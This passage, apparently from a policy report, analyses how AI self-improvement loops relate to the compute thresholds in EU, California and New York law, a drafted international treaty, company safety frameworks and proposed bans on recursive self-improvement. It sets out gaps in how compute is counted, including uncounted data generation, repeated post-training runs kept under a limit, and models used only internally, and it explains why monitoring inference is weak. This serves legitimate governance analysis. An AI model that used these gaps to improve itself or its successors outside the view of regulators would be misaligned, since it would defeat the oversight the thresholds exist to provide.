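| 1 | 32-fold | 100,000-fold | None |

After three rounds, a loop that will stop at 18-fold is only about a factor of two behind one that will reach 100,000-fold. Many published experiments stop after about three rounds. As the gain per round falls, each OOM also takes more compute. If every round uses the same compute and r is 0.6, each OOM gained in the fifth round takes 7.7 times as much compute as in the first.

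One theory predicts a constant r below 1. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, assume that the generation–verification gap determines how fast a model improves. Training narrows the gap, so each round's gain is smaller than the last by a constant factor. Their curves fitted ten training epochs well. For one 1-billion-parameter model, the gap closed at a rate of 0.244 per epoch, which gives r = e^(−0.244) ≈ 0.78. But they fitted the curves to the model's uncertainty on its training problems, and a model can become more certain without its accuracy improving as much.

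*SCOPE* (2026) gives a similar figure in test scores. It trained Qwen3-8B for six rounds on open-ended tasks such as research reports and creative writing. The average score rose from 37.7 to 44.8, with gains of 2.0, 2.2, 1.2 and 0.8 points in the first four rounds and 0.4 in the last. The overall decline corresponds to an r of about 0.7. At that rate, all further rounds together would add about one more point. The second round gained more than the first, so an r estimated from only two rounds can be above 1 even when the loop is about to slow down.

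Other loops stop improving sooner. *π-Play* (2026), which trains search agents, made most of its gains in the first round and levelled off after the second. *SQL-Zero* (2026) trained models to turn questions into database queries and found that repeated rounds did not build on the initial gain. The variety of the model's outputs, measured as entropy, fell from 0.34 to about 0.06 by the third round. According to *J-Zero* (2026), the earlier systems R-Zero and G-Zero peaked in round two and then got worse.

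After ten rounds, *J-Zero* had gained 9.5 points on tasks with checkable answers and 11.2 on tasks without them, and it was still improving. Unlike many loops, it also trains the model that judges the answers, so the judge can improve along with the solver. In *RemoteZero* (2026), which locates objects in satellite images, gains on a fixed set of images had shrunk to between 0.2 and 0.5 points by round six. Experiments with a growing set of images suggested that a shortage of data caused most of the slowdown.

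These results fit the argument by Liu, Qi and colleagues in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) that a loop keeps improving only if each round gives the model more to learn than the last. They recommend bringing in outside information and increasing the model's size and inference budget as the loop proceeds, both of which make later rounds require more resources. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) similarly finds that once a model has learned what its new data can teach, further training amounts to the model imitating itself.

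None of these values of r is measured in OOMs of training compute. A point gained near the top of a test may take more compute than one gained in the middle, so gains that shrink in points may shrink less in OOMs. The value of r also depends on the size of a round. An r of 0.6 per round is the same as 0.95 per tenth of a round, so the values from AlphaGo Zero's 1,160 batches of games and the puzzle experiment's two rounds are not comparable.

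Combining several runs can also hide a lack of progress. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes an experiment whose pooled results passed its test for improvement over successive generations. But each generation's gain had come from a single run, so the experiment had not shown any model improving twice. The researchers then required separate lines of models to pass at every step.

The Darwin Gödel Machine gained more when improved agents made the changes, which hints at what could raise r. This is some evidence that r was higher than it would otherwise have been, but not evidence that it reached 1.

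### Why every price has a date

A CEG compares a technique with ordinary training at a particular time, and ordinary training keeps getting more efficient. By an older estimate, based on data from 2012 to 2023, the pretraining compute needed for a given capability fell about threefold each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it fitted a line through the models that had set a new low for the training compute needed to reach it. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement was about 60-fold. For the following year the author expected about 20-fold, with an 80% chance of between 2-fold and 200-fold.

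A CEG of 10 equals about nine months of progress if the annual trend is 20-fold, or about two years if it is threefold. But the newer estimates of that trend include post-training gains, including those from reasoning training and distillation, so multiplying the trend by either technique's CEG would count part of the gain twice.

Inference is also getting cheaper, by 5- to 73-fold a year on the estimates given earlier. A weighted average of Ruiloba Portilla's data gave 32,000-fold, largely because o1 was initially very expensive. The average was 27-fold without the score level that o1 distorted. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may exaggerate such declines, since distilled models do unusually well on them. It also warns that models may eventually become too small to work as capable general agents.

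Model design is changing the exchange rate too. Ruiloba Portilla found that models are shrinking relative to the compute-optimal size, with the ratio halving about every 15 months. A smaller model can make more attempts with the same compute, so an exchange rate measured on models from 2024 may not hold for later models.

For a technique that spends most of its compute on generating data, the price ratio could therefore move either way. If the compute for generating the data fell fivefold in a year while the compute for equivalent training fell 20-fold, the ratio would rise fourfold. If the cost of generating data fell 73-fold instead, the ratio would fall almost fourfold. The real change would be smaller, because the 73-fold figure is in dollars and includes cheaper hardware, while the training figure counts only FLOP.

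## What legal compute thresholds count

Several laws use training compute to decide which AI models need oversight, but some techniques can improve a model a great deal while adding little to its training compute. How much a technique adds for legal purposes depends on which operations the law counts, and the rules in the European Union, California and New York differ on this.

### Why laws use training compute

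Training compute gives regulators a measure they can use before test results are available, which matters if they want to act before a dangerous model reaches the public. Developers can estimate the compute for a large training run before it begins because they have to reserve the hardware in advance. Compute also combines parameter count and data size in a single figure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how it interprets the EU's AI Act, give both reasons. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for capability but considers a compute threshold the most suitable approach for now, since it found no practical way to list everything a general-purpose model must be able to do.

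Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the academic case for this approach in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that compute correlates with capability and risk, and that regulators can measure it early and verify it from outside. They think a threshold should be an initial filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, and should not by itself determine which safety measures a developer must take. Ord cites their work in noting that a threshold can single out a handful of systems and leave the great majority unregulated.

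### The three thresholds

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that the model will pass it, which may be before training ends. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

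A provider may contest this presumption by submitting benchmark results and other evidence that its model is not among the most advanced, although planned safeguards are not grounds for an exemption. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The duties have applied since August 2025 and became enforceable on August 2, 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

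California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026 and sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). They must report a safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death.

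New York's RAISE Act has the same threshold but does not take effect until January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed the amendments she had negotiated with the legislature on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and any model distilled from one of them. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendments removed the cost test and the distillation clause, leaving a definition worded almost identically to California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that New York's Department of Financial Services gets broad power to write and enforce rules under the Act. The department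 may therefore be able to clarify how developers should count operations.

### What goes into the total

The AI Act's preamble lists pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (data produced by a model) as parts of cumulative training compute. The European Commission takes this to mean that providers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including compute used to generate data that is later rejected. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer could not have selected the ten without generating the rest.

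| Compute used for | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
| Generating private training data, including rejected samples | Counted | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher for distillation | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Modifying another company's model | Modifier becomes a provider above one third of the original compute | Later training counted, but no set fraction |
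| Answering users | Not counted | Not counted |

The Commission does not count compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, which may be indistinguishable from other public data. It also excludes compute used for model evaluations, for training reward models, and for research that improves a model only through what people learn. In distillation, compute used to generate any private examples for the student counts, but compute used to train the teacher does not.

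In California and New York, the compute total includes "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The law firm Davis Polk says it covers the original training run and any later training of an existing foundation model. The definition does not mention data generation separately. A regulator could argue that generating data is part of training on it, while a developer could argue that the total includes only operations that change the model. Data generation and training are hard to separate in reinforcement learning, because the model generates its attempts during training.

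Under the EU's one-third rule, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The limit is a fraction because training on the same data takes more compute with a larger model. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. A company that exceeds the limit with a systemic-risk model must notify the European Commission and meet the stricter duties. The Commission's *General FAQ* says this will happen only in exceptional circumstances.

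The Commission chose one third because it expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly. Smaller modifications can also do so. Ho and Berg estimate that reasoning training had a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of about 10, and it probably took less than 20% more compute. The rule is therefore a better test of how much work the modifier did than of how much the model changed.

### One model under different rules

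Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain a model, 3 × 10^24 to generate private training data and 2 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. It keeps a tenth of the data it generates. Suppose too that each answer to a user takes 2 × 10^15 FLOP, as in the earlier 100-billion-parameter example. The total depends on the counting rule:

| What the rule counts | Total in FLOP | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
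| Pretraining only | 6.0 × 10^24 | No |
| Pretraining and reinforcement learning | 8.0 × 10^24 | No |
| Pretraining, reinforcement learning and the data that the developer kept | 8.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Pretraining, reinforcement learning and all generated data (the EU rule) | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |
| The EU rule plus 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a separate teacher | 1.6 × 10^25 | Yes |
| The EU rule plus 10 billion answers to users | 3.1 × 10^25 | Yes |

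Generating the rejected data took 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and the model exceeds the EU threshold only because the guidelines count that compute. The California and New York laws would not cover this model under any of these rules. A model ten times the scale would total 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP with data generation and 8 × 10^25 without it, so whether the state laws apply would depend on whether data generation counts, which both states leave open.

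The Commission accepts compute estimates that are accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30%. If a provider reports 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.43 × 10^25, so it could fall on either side of the threshold. Providers must document their assumptions and the uncertainty.

### Which loops leave a trace

Whether a loop adds to the legal total depends mainly on whether it trains the model:

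| Loop or technique | EU total | California and New York total |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on checkable problems | Includes it | Includes it |
| Fine-tuning on a model's own checked answers | Includes the training and all the answers, even rejected ones | Includes the training; unclear for the answers |
| Distillation from a stronger model | Includes the student's training and the teacher's private examples | Includes the student's training; unclear for the examples |
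| An agent that rewrites its scaffold | Probably no trace | Probably no trace |
| An agent that finds a more efficient way to train | No trace of the gain; the total may fall | No trace of the gain; the total may fall |
| More attempts or longer thinking for users | No trace | No trace |

Self-play, which generated AlphaGo Zero's training data, took more than 99% of its training compute, so a rule that counted only the updates to its network would have missed nearly all of the total. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models would not cover AlphaGo Zero in any case. The Commission's examples exclude a model trained only to play chess or video games, even at 10^24 FLOP.

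When a language-model loop repeatedly trains the same model, the compute from each round adds to a running total. The Commission treats a model's life as starting with its large pretraining run and including everything the provider does to the model afterwards. If a model has used 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP and each round of self-training adds 2 × 10^23, it passes 10^25 in the eighth round. The provider has to watch for this and notify the Commission, even if the model is already on the market.

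The total can include a loop's compute without reflecting how much the loop improves the model. If a model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain and its reasoning training took 3.75% as much, the same share as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, the total would be only 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP. With a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 10, the model would perform on reasoning tests like an ordinary model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP. If reasoning training took 20% as much compute as pretraining, Ho and Berg's upper limit, the total would be 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the EU threshold.

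Distillation can add even less to the compute total. For R1's 32-billion-parameter student, generating the training examples and fine-tuning on them would add about 0.2% to the pretraining compute, while including the teacher's training would add about 80%. New York's original distillation clause avoided this problem because it depended on which model was the teacher, regardless of how much compute the student used.

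A scaffold search does not change the model's parameters, so it is hard to describe as training. Even if regulators counted it, the Darwin Gödel Machine's entire run would be only about 0.1% of the EU threshold. Faster kernels such as AlphaEvolve's save hardware time but do not change the number of operations. A loop that finds a better learning method can lower a model's total by reducing the operations needed to reach the same capability.

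The guidelines also do not settle whether compute used for automated research counts. They exclude compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as compute used for exploratory work on more efficient training. If an agent runs the experiments, draws the lessons and changes the training code itself, this exclusion does not clearly apply, and the agent's compute would probably count under the general rule. The amount could still be small compared with the compute used in the training run it improves.

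### Does the threshold still pick out the right models?

Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds are shortsighted. Ansari summarises her argument in *Beyond Training* (2026) as a claim that the relationship between training compute and risk is not stable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Thresholds also do not count what a model gains from the way people use it.

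The smallest model distilled from R1 supports part of this argument. Under the earlier assumptions, its pretraining took about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, a sixtieth of the EU threshold. It still beat GPT-4o on the AIME but trailed it on GPQA Diamond. Its low compute total was therefore a poor guide to its mathematical ability, though a better guide to its broader knowledge.

In an early 2025 essay, Ord argued that the inference gains implied by his rule of thumb threatened to break the whole approach of using compute thresholds, because they could lift a model far above the level its training compute suggests. He expected the problem to appear first where someone uses a very large amount of inference on a few important tasks. He also suggested that OpenAI's deep research system, which was based on o3, might outperform a system pretrained with 10^26 FLOP while technically staying below that threshold.

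Adding inference to the legal total would cause other problems. Ord describes the present aim as regulating "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects", but a total that included inference would depend on how much people used a model after its release. In the worked example, 10 billion answers nearly tripled the total without making the model more capable. A weak but popular model could exceed the threshold while a stronger one with few users stayed below it. Developers would also no longer be able to calculate the total before release, and being able to do so is one of the main reasons for using compute as the measure.

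One alternative is a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from a lot of inference. Ord thinks this could preserve compute thresholds but would make them more complex and less clear-cut. Another is to test models' capabilities directly while allowing them plenty of inference. Ord notes that the EU could do this under the AI Act by using its designation power, but that SB 53 does not allow it.

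The main defence of thresholds is that training compute still limits what inference can add. In the public results that Ruiloba Portilla pooled, models with more training scored higher at every inference budget, and the plateaus described earlier limit how much of the gap extra inference can close. Ruiloba Portilla also cites Huang and colleagues' finding that models below a certain size cannot learn rare and complex tasks even from unlimited data. More inference would not obviously supply skills that a model was too small to learn.

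This evidence supports using a threshold to rank models from the same period. It gives weaker support for treating every model below a fixed threshold as safe, because newer models achieve more with the same training and inference compute. Ruiloba Portilla also considers the loop in which models generate data to train better models a continuing challenge. Such a loop could improve a model without increasing the compute needed for each answer, so a limit on the returns to inference for users would not prevent that improvement.

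By October 2025, Ord had softened the conclusion, saying that inference "complicates" thresholds but that regulators need not abandon them. Highly trained models benefit from inference too, so the most capable systems are still likely to be above the threshold. The Code of Practice, which sets out how providers can meet the AI Act's duties for the most advanced models, also requires providers to consider inference when they assess risks. Models above the threshold therefore get an assessment that covers what inference adds.

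A compute threshold can cover a model that is not dangerous, in which case the provider has extra work but can contest the classification. It can also miss a dangerous model. The EU can still designate that model, but only if the Commission learns about it, for instance through an alert from its scientific panel. Misses are more likely when gains don't add to the compute total, because a provider below the threshold doesn't have to report them as a change in compute.

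The EU threshold is also becoming outdated. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models were expected to exceed it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite calls from experts and EU governments. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. In September, Ansari still gave 10^25 FLOP as the figure in force.

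Progress in training methods gives regulators one reason to lower the threshold and another to raise it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the older and lower estimate, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in late 2023 took only about 6 × 10^23 by April 2026. A regulator worried about a fixed level of danger would therefore lower the threshold. But the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the threshold should rise on that definition because, as those models improve, one trained with 10^25 FLOP is less likely to be among them.

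### Models that stay inside the company

A total above the threshold does not always create a duty. Ord points out that the AI Act requires oversight only once a provider places a model on the EU market, so a company could improve its best models without outsiders knowing. However, the European Commission counts some internal use as placing a model on the market, including use in processes essential for providing a product or service to others. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that an in-house model is outside the Act.

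The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This matters for self-improvement because a company may use its strongest model only to build the next one. That use could arguably count as research of this kind or as an essential step in providing a product, and the Commission's examples do not address it.

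### Overseeing inference itself

In *Beyond Training* (September 2026), Ansari examines rules that would apply when a model runs. He agrees that a training threshold is useful as a first screen but argues that it cannot govern what happens after training. He lists the EU's threshold as not covering inference. This is correct for inference for users, but the EU's guidelines do count inference that produces private training data.

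The review rates 20 ways to monitor use, verify what a system is doing or enforce limits on it. For 15 of them, at least one major provider already runs the underlying commercial technology, but according to Ansari, that technology would work as a legal control only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium capabilities. None of the 20 would be adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Further fine-tuning can also remove safeguards built into a model, although controls on the platform around it may survive.

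The ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second rater independently scored seven of the 20 mechanisms, agreed exactly on five and was one step more cautious on the other two.

Compute providers could apply such controls. Ansari cites proposals by Janet Egan, Lennart Heim and others for cloud companies to verify their customers' identities and keep records, much as banks do. These checks are fairly simple for training runs, which usually involve a large, identifiable customer and a long computing job. Inference involves huge numbers of small requests, many of them from software, and monitoring each one would intrude far more on users' privacy. Cloud companies also cannot monitor open models that people run on their own hardware.

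## Rules aimed at automated improvement itself

The statutory thresholds classify models by size, and a self-improvement loop counts toward them only through the operations it adds to a model's total. Other proposals target the loop itself. Some cap the compute developers may use to improve a model, while others address what AI systems can do for AI research or how long they work without people.

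### A separate limit for post-training

The Technical Governance Team at MIRI, the nonprofit that wants limits on training compute, has drafted a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China and three compute limits:

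| Limit | What happens above it |
|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP, any training run | The developer reports the run in advance, hands over its code and data, and needs written approval from US and Chinese inspectors |
| 10^23 FLOP, post-training run | Ban |
| 10^24 FLOP, any training run | Ban |

The draft counts all further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, which is the main reason for the separate limit. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many had published the parameters. Scher and colleagues reason that a treaty could not stop people from running the published models but could stop people from modifying them heavily. Without the lower limit, anyone could legally train a published model with almost another 10^24 FLOP.

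Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities, but they chose to limit compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. They set the limit at 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025, to leave room for better training methods.

### What 10^23 FLOP can buy

The price ratio used throughout this comparison can be rearranged to give the gain that a fixed amount of compute buys:

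CEG = 1 + compute used / (price ratio × original training compute)

The table applies this to a loop that uses the full 10^23 FLOP:

| Original training compute | Price ratio 0.004 | Price ratio 0.05 | Price ratio 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 26 | 3 | 1.1 |
| 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 9.3 | 1.7 | 1.03 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3.5 | 1.2 | 1.01 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1.25 | 1.02 | 1.001 |

At a ratio of 0.05, the allowance is equivalent to 2 × 10^24 FLOP of extra training, regardless of model size. That triples the effective compute of a new model trained just below the ban's compute threshold, which equals a year of progress in training methods at the threefold annual rate Scher and colleagues assume. At a ratio of 1, the same loop increases that model's effective compute by 10%, or about a month of progress.

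The measured cases support using a ratio of 0.05 for an early round judged on the skill it trains, and 1 for a late round or a modest gain. The self-written Python puzzles had a ratio of 0.06 under the most pessimistic assumption about rejected answers, and R1's 32-billion-parameter student had a ratio of 0.09 with the whole teacher included. Ratios are closer to 1 when the gain is smaller. The second round of the puzzle loop may have had a ratio of up to 0.6 on its own, and the R1 student's ratio would be 0.8 if its CEG were 2 instead of the assumed 10.

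Reasoning training used less compute than either. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 101,000 GPU-hours, or 10^23 FLOP at the rate assumed earlier, almost exactly the proposed limit. With a CEG of 10, its price ratio is 0.004. The limit would have come close to permitting the training that turned an ordinary model into a reasoning model.

Distillation falls far below the limit. Fine-tuning R1's 32-billion-parameter student took 2.1 × 10^21 FLOP, about a fifth of the amount that triggers monitoring. Generating the training examples and fine-tuning on them took about 7,100 GPU-hours in total. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored, and a 16-chip cluster could do all of this in about 18 days.

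### Gaps in the count

The draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters. The definition gives reinforcement learning and repeated self-play as examples but does not mention data generation. A regulator could easily count the practice games in AlphaGo Zero's total, but a developer who generates a dataset first and trains on it later could argue that only the training counts. If generation took nine tenths of the compute and was not counted, the loop could use 10^24 FLOP in all. At a ratio of 0.05, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would then gain 21-fold instead of threefold.

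Inspectors could still see part of such a loop, since the report on any run above 10^22 FLOP has to include all the training data. They could see that a model had written the data, even if the compute did not count.

Repeated runs are a bigger problem, because the ban applies to "any post-training run" above the limit and the draft's definitions leave unclear whether successive runs on the same model add up. Read literally, the ban would allow ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each, which together use nine times the limit. The EU's guidelines avoid this by using a running total for each model.

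Better methods also reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. If methods improve threefold a year, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 with 10^24 FLOP after one year. At the 20-fold rate in the newer forecast, the developer would need only 1.5 × 10^23. Scher and colleagues accept that compute limits alone would fail for this reason, so the draft also bans research that advances frontier AI and restricts training runs above 10^22 FLOP to techniques on an approved list. They worry most about sudden advances that make better use of inference or fine-tuning, because these could come with little warning. Most of the loops covered so far fit that description.

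The research ban would depend on interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think the ban is feasible partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Agents that can do the research undermine that argument, since anyone with enough chips can run more of them. The draft acknowledges that once a model can substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which is more invasive, but it assumes that the halt comes before then.

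The case for compute limits is still strong. Training at this scale needs large numbers of specialised chips that inspectors can find and count, and a developer knows in advance whether a run is legal. Ruiloba Portilla, whose study tested the draft's thresholds against public results, recommends continuously tracking how far inference gains depend on training compute, so that governments can adjust the limits. The study leaves open how much margin to leave for those gains.

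### Company triggers for AI research ability

The leading developers' safety frameworks set thresholds by capability. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set the "High" threshold for self-improvement at a model that helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to a 2024 baseline. The "Critical" threshold is fully automated AI research. One sign would be a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

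Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also has two levels. A model reaches the first if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the second if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same total cost.

Anthropic's May 2025 policy defined one of its thresholds in a unit close to the one used here, "effective" training compute, which is actual compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. The threshold was about 1,000-fold growth in one year in the effective compute of the world's most capable model. Between 2018 and 2024 that quantity grew about 35-fold a year on average, so growth of that size took about two years.

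That threshold can be priced. Suppose ordinary progress supplies the usual factor of 35 and self-improvement loops have to supply another 35. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the loops would need:

| Price ratio | Compute needed for a CEG of 35 |
|---|---|
| 0.004 | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 0.05 | 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 1 | 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP |

Under the two higher compute estimates, the loops would use more than the original training run, so a regulator who counted all their compute would be very unlikely to miss them. Under the estimate based on R1-Zero's training, the same acceleration would add only 14% to the original run's compute.

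### How Anthropic's threshold worked in 2026

Anthropic has come close to such a threshold. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company's assessments rely on internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, and most of this evidence is unpublished. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on these risks. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because of its small sample, its coarse questions, its framing, and earlier research that found people answer such questions unreliably.

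In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

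METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A threshold of two is hard to apply when the measurement is so uncertain that a company could in good faith report a figure above or below it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's separate estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

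METR's review also came late, sixteen weeks after July 15, which is about as long as the time horizons METR measures now take to double. OpenAI's test for sustained acceleration has the same weakness by design, because the company can confirm it only after the models have been speeding up research for several months.

These triggers rightly measure automated improvement itself. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, and it tentatively estimated, as Lorica reports it, that AI assistance accounted for about 80%. A rule based only on training compute would therefore have missed most of the change. The weakness of these triggers is that each company writes its own threshold, supplies the evidence and decides what to publish.

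### Bans on self-improving AI

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would make some of these capabilities illegal. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban superintelligence, defined partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the summary calls "the corporate death penalty".

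The proposed ban would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "precursor" traits. The first, as quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

Other members of Congress want something narrower. Representative Ro Khanna planned a Human Control Over AI Act that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). In November Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and called a "skinny bill" on the subject a priority for the next Congress. When an interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill. According to Reason, that bill uses the term only once and does not define it.

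Without a definition, the wording covers cases with very small gains. AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini's kernel is automation of AI development, though its CEG is only about 1.01. The Darwin Gödel Machine would probably qualify too, and on a literal reading, so might the small GPT-Neo models that wrote their own training puzzles.

Reason argues that the bill would outlaw the leading models already in use. The sponsors' press release describes today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI", which matches the first trait. The article also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, and that the bill punishes systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done.

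The last objection is weaker than the others if the danger is real, because a ban imposed only after harm occurred could come too late. A ban also does not require anyone to measure an acceleration of 1.97 against a threshold of 2. Because the bill covers internal deployment, it would apply to models that stay inside a company, which the EU's rules may miss.

Some supporters of regulation still oppose the bill. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years, may be necessary, but considers a permanent ban by one country excessive. A workable version of the bill would at least have to set a minimum size of improvement. For example, a ban on agents that raise effective training compute by more than a stated factor in a year would not cover AlphaEvolve's kernel, but it would bring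 back the measurement problem that a ban is supposed to avoid.

### Counting a whole company's compute

A regulator could instead set a threshold on the total compute a company uses for AI research. This would cover failed experiments, rejected data, teacher models and the agents that run experiments, and the regulator would not have to decide which model each operation belongs to. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have trained o3 on data from many runs of o1. A company-wide total would count the compute for those runs once, without assigning it to either model.

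California's revenue test is already a kind of company-level threshold. A spending threshold would be easier to audit than a compute or capability threshold because companies already keep accounts. But the amount of compute it corresponds to would change with hardware prices. At $2 per GPU-hour and the 10^18 useful FLOP per hour assumed earlier, 10^26 FLOP costs $200 million. If the price of computing halved, the same budget would buy 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

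Company totals are a poor measure of danger. A company could exceed the threshold by training many harmless video or advertising models. A company that freed a million GPU-hours with AlphaEvolve's kernel and used them for other research would report the same total as before but get more from it. Small companies could also acquire strong capabilities while staying far below any likely threshold. At the same prices, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning cost about $200,000, and distilling R1 into its 32-billion-parameter student cost about $14,000. These figures exclude the earlier training of the models they started from.

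Measures of a company's output have similar problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. METR's estimate that the pace of progress roughly doubled suggests how large the overstatement can be.

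### Limiting how long agents act alone

A regulator could also limit the number of steps an agent takes without human involvement, regardless of size. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) argues for this approach because much of an agent's ability comes from inference, which training compute thresholds do not cover.

Osogami considers a limit on inference compute and rejects it for four reasons. Researchers know less about how capability grows with inference than with training. Several people may run the same agent in parallel, possibly without knowing of each other. One run can store results for another to use, so it is unclear where a run begins and ends. And an agent that learns as it works makes inference hard to separate from training.

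The alternative relies on experience with shorter sequences of actions. If everyone knows that sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk, then sequences of T actions should carry low risk too, and regulators can allow them. Sequences of thousands or millions of optimised actions would remain illegal until there was evidence that they were safe. An agent's actions are easier to observe than its effects on the world, and the rule applies regardless of how the developer produced the agent's abilities.

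The limit depends heavily on what counts as an action. In Osogami's account, an action can be anything from a single word to a physical movement, so a 10,000-token answer could be one action or about 10,000. AlphaGo Zero made roughly a billion moves without human input in its three-day run, more than any coding agent is likely to make, and all were harmless because they were in a board game. A usable rule would have to exempt practice inside a simulation, but many loops improve through such practice.

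The reasoning from T − 1 to T can also be repeated indefinitely. Each extension looks safe because the previous one was, so the rule could eventually approve a very long sequence that no one has judged as a whole.

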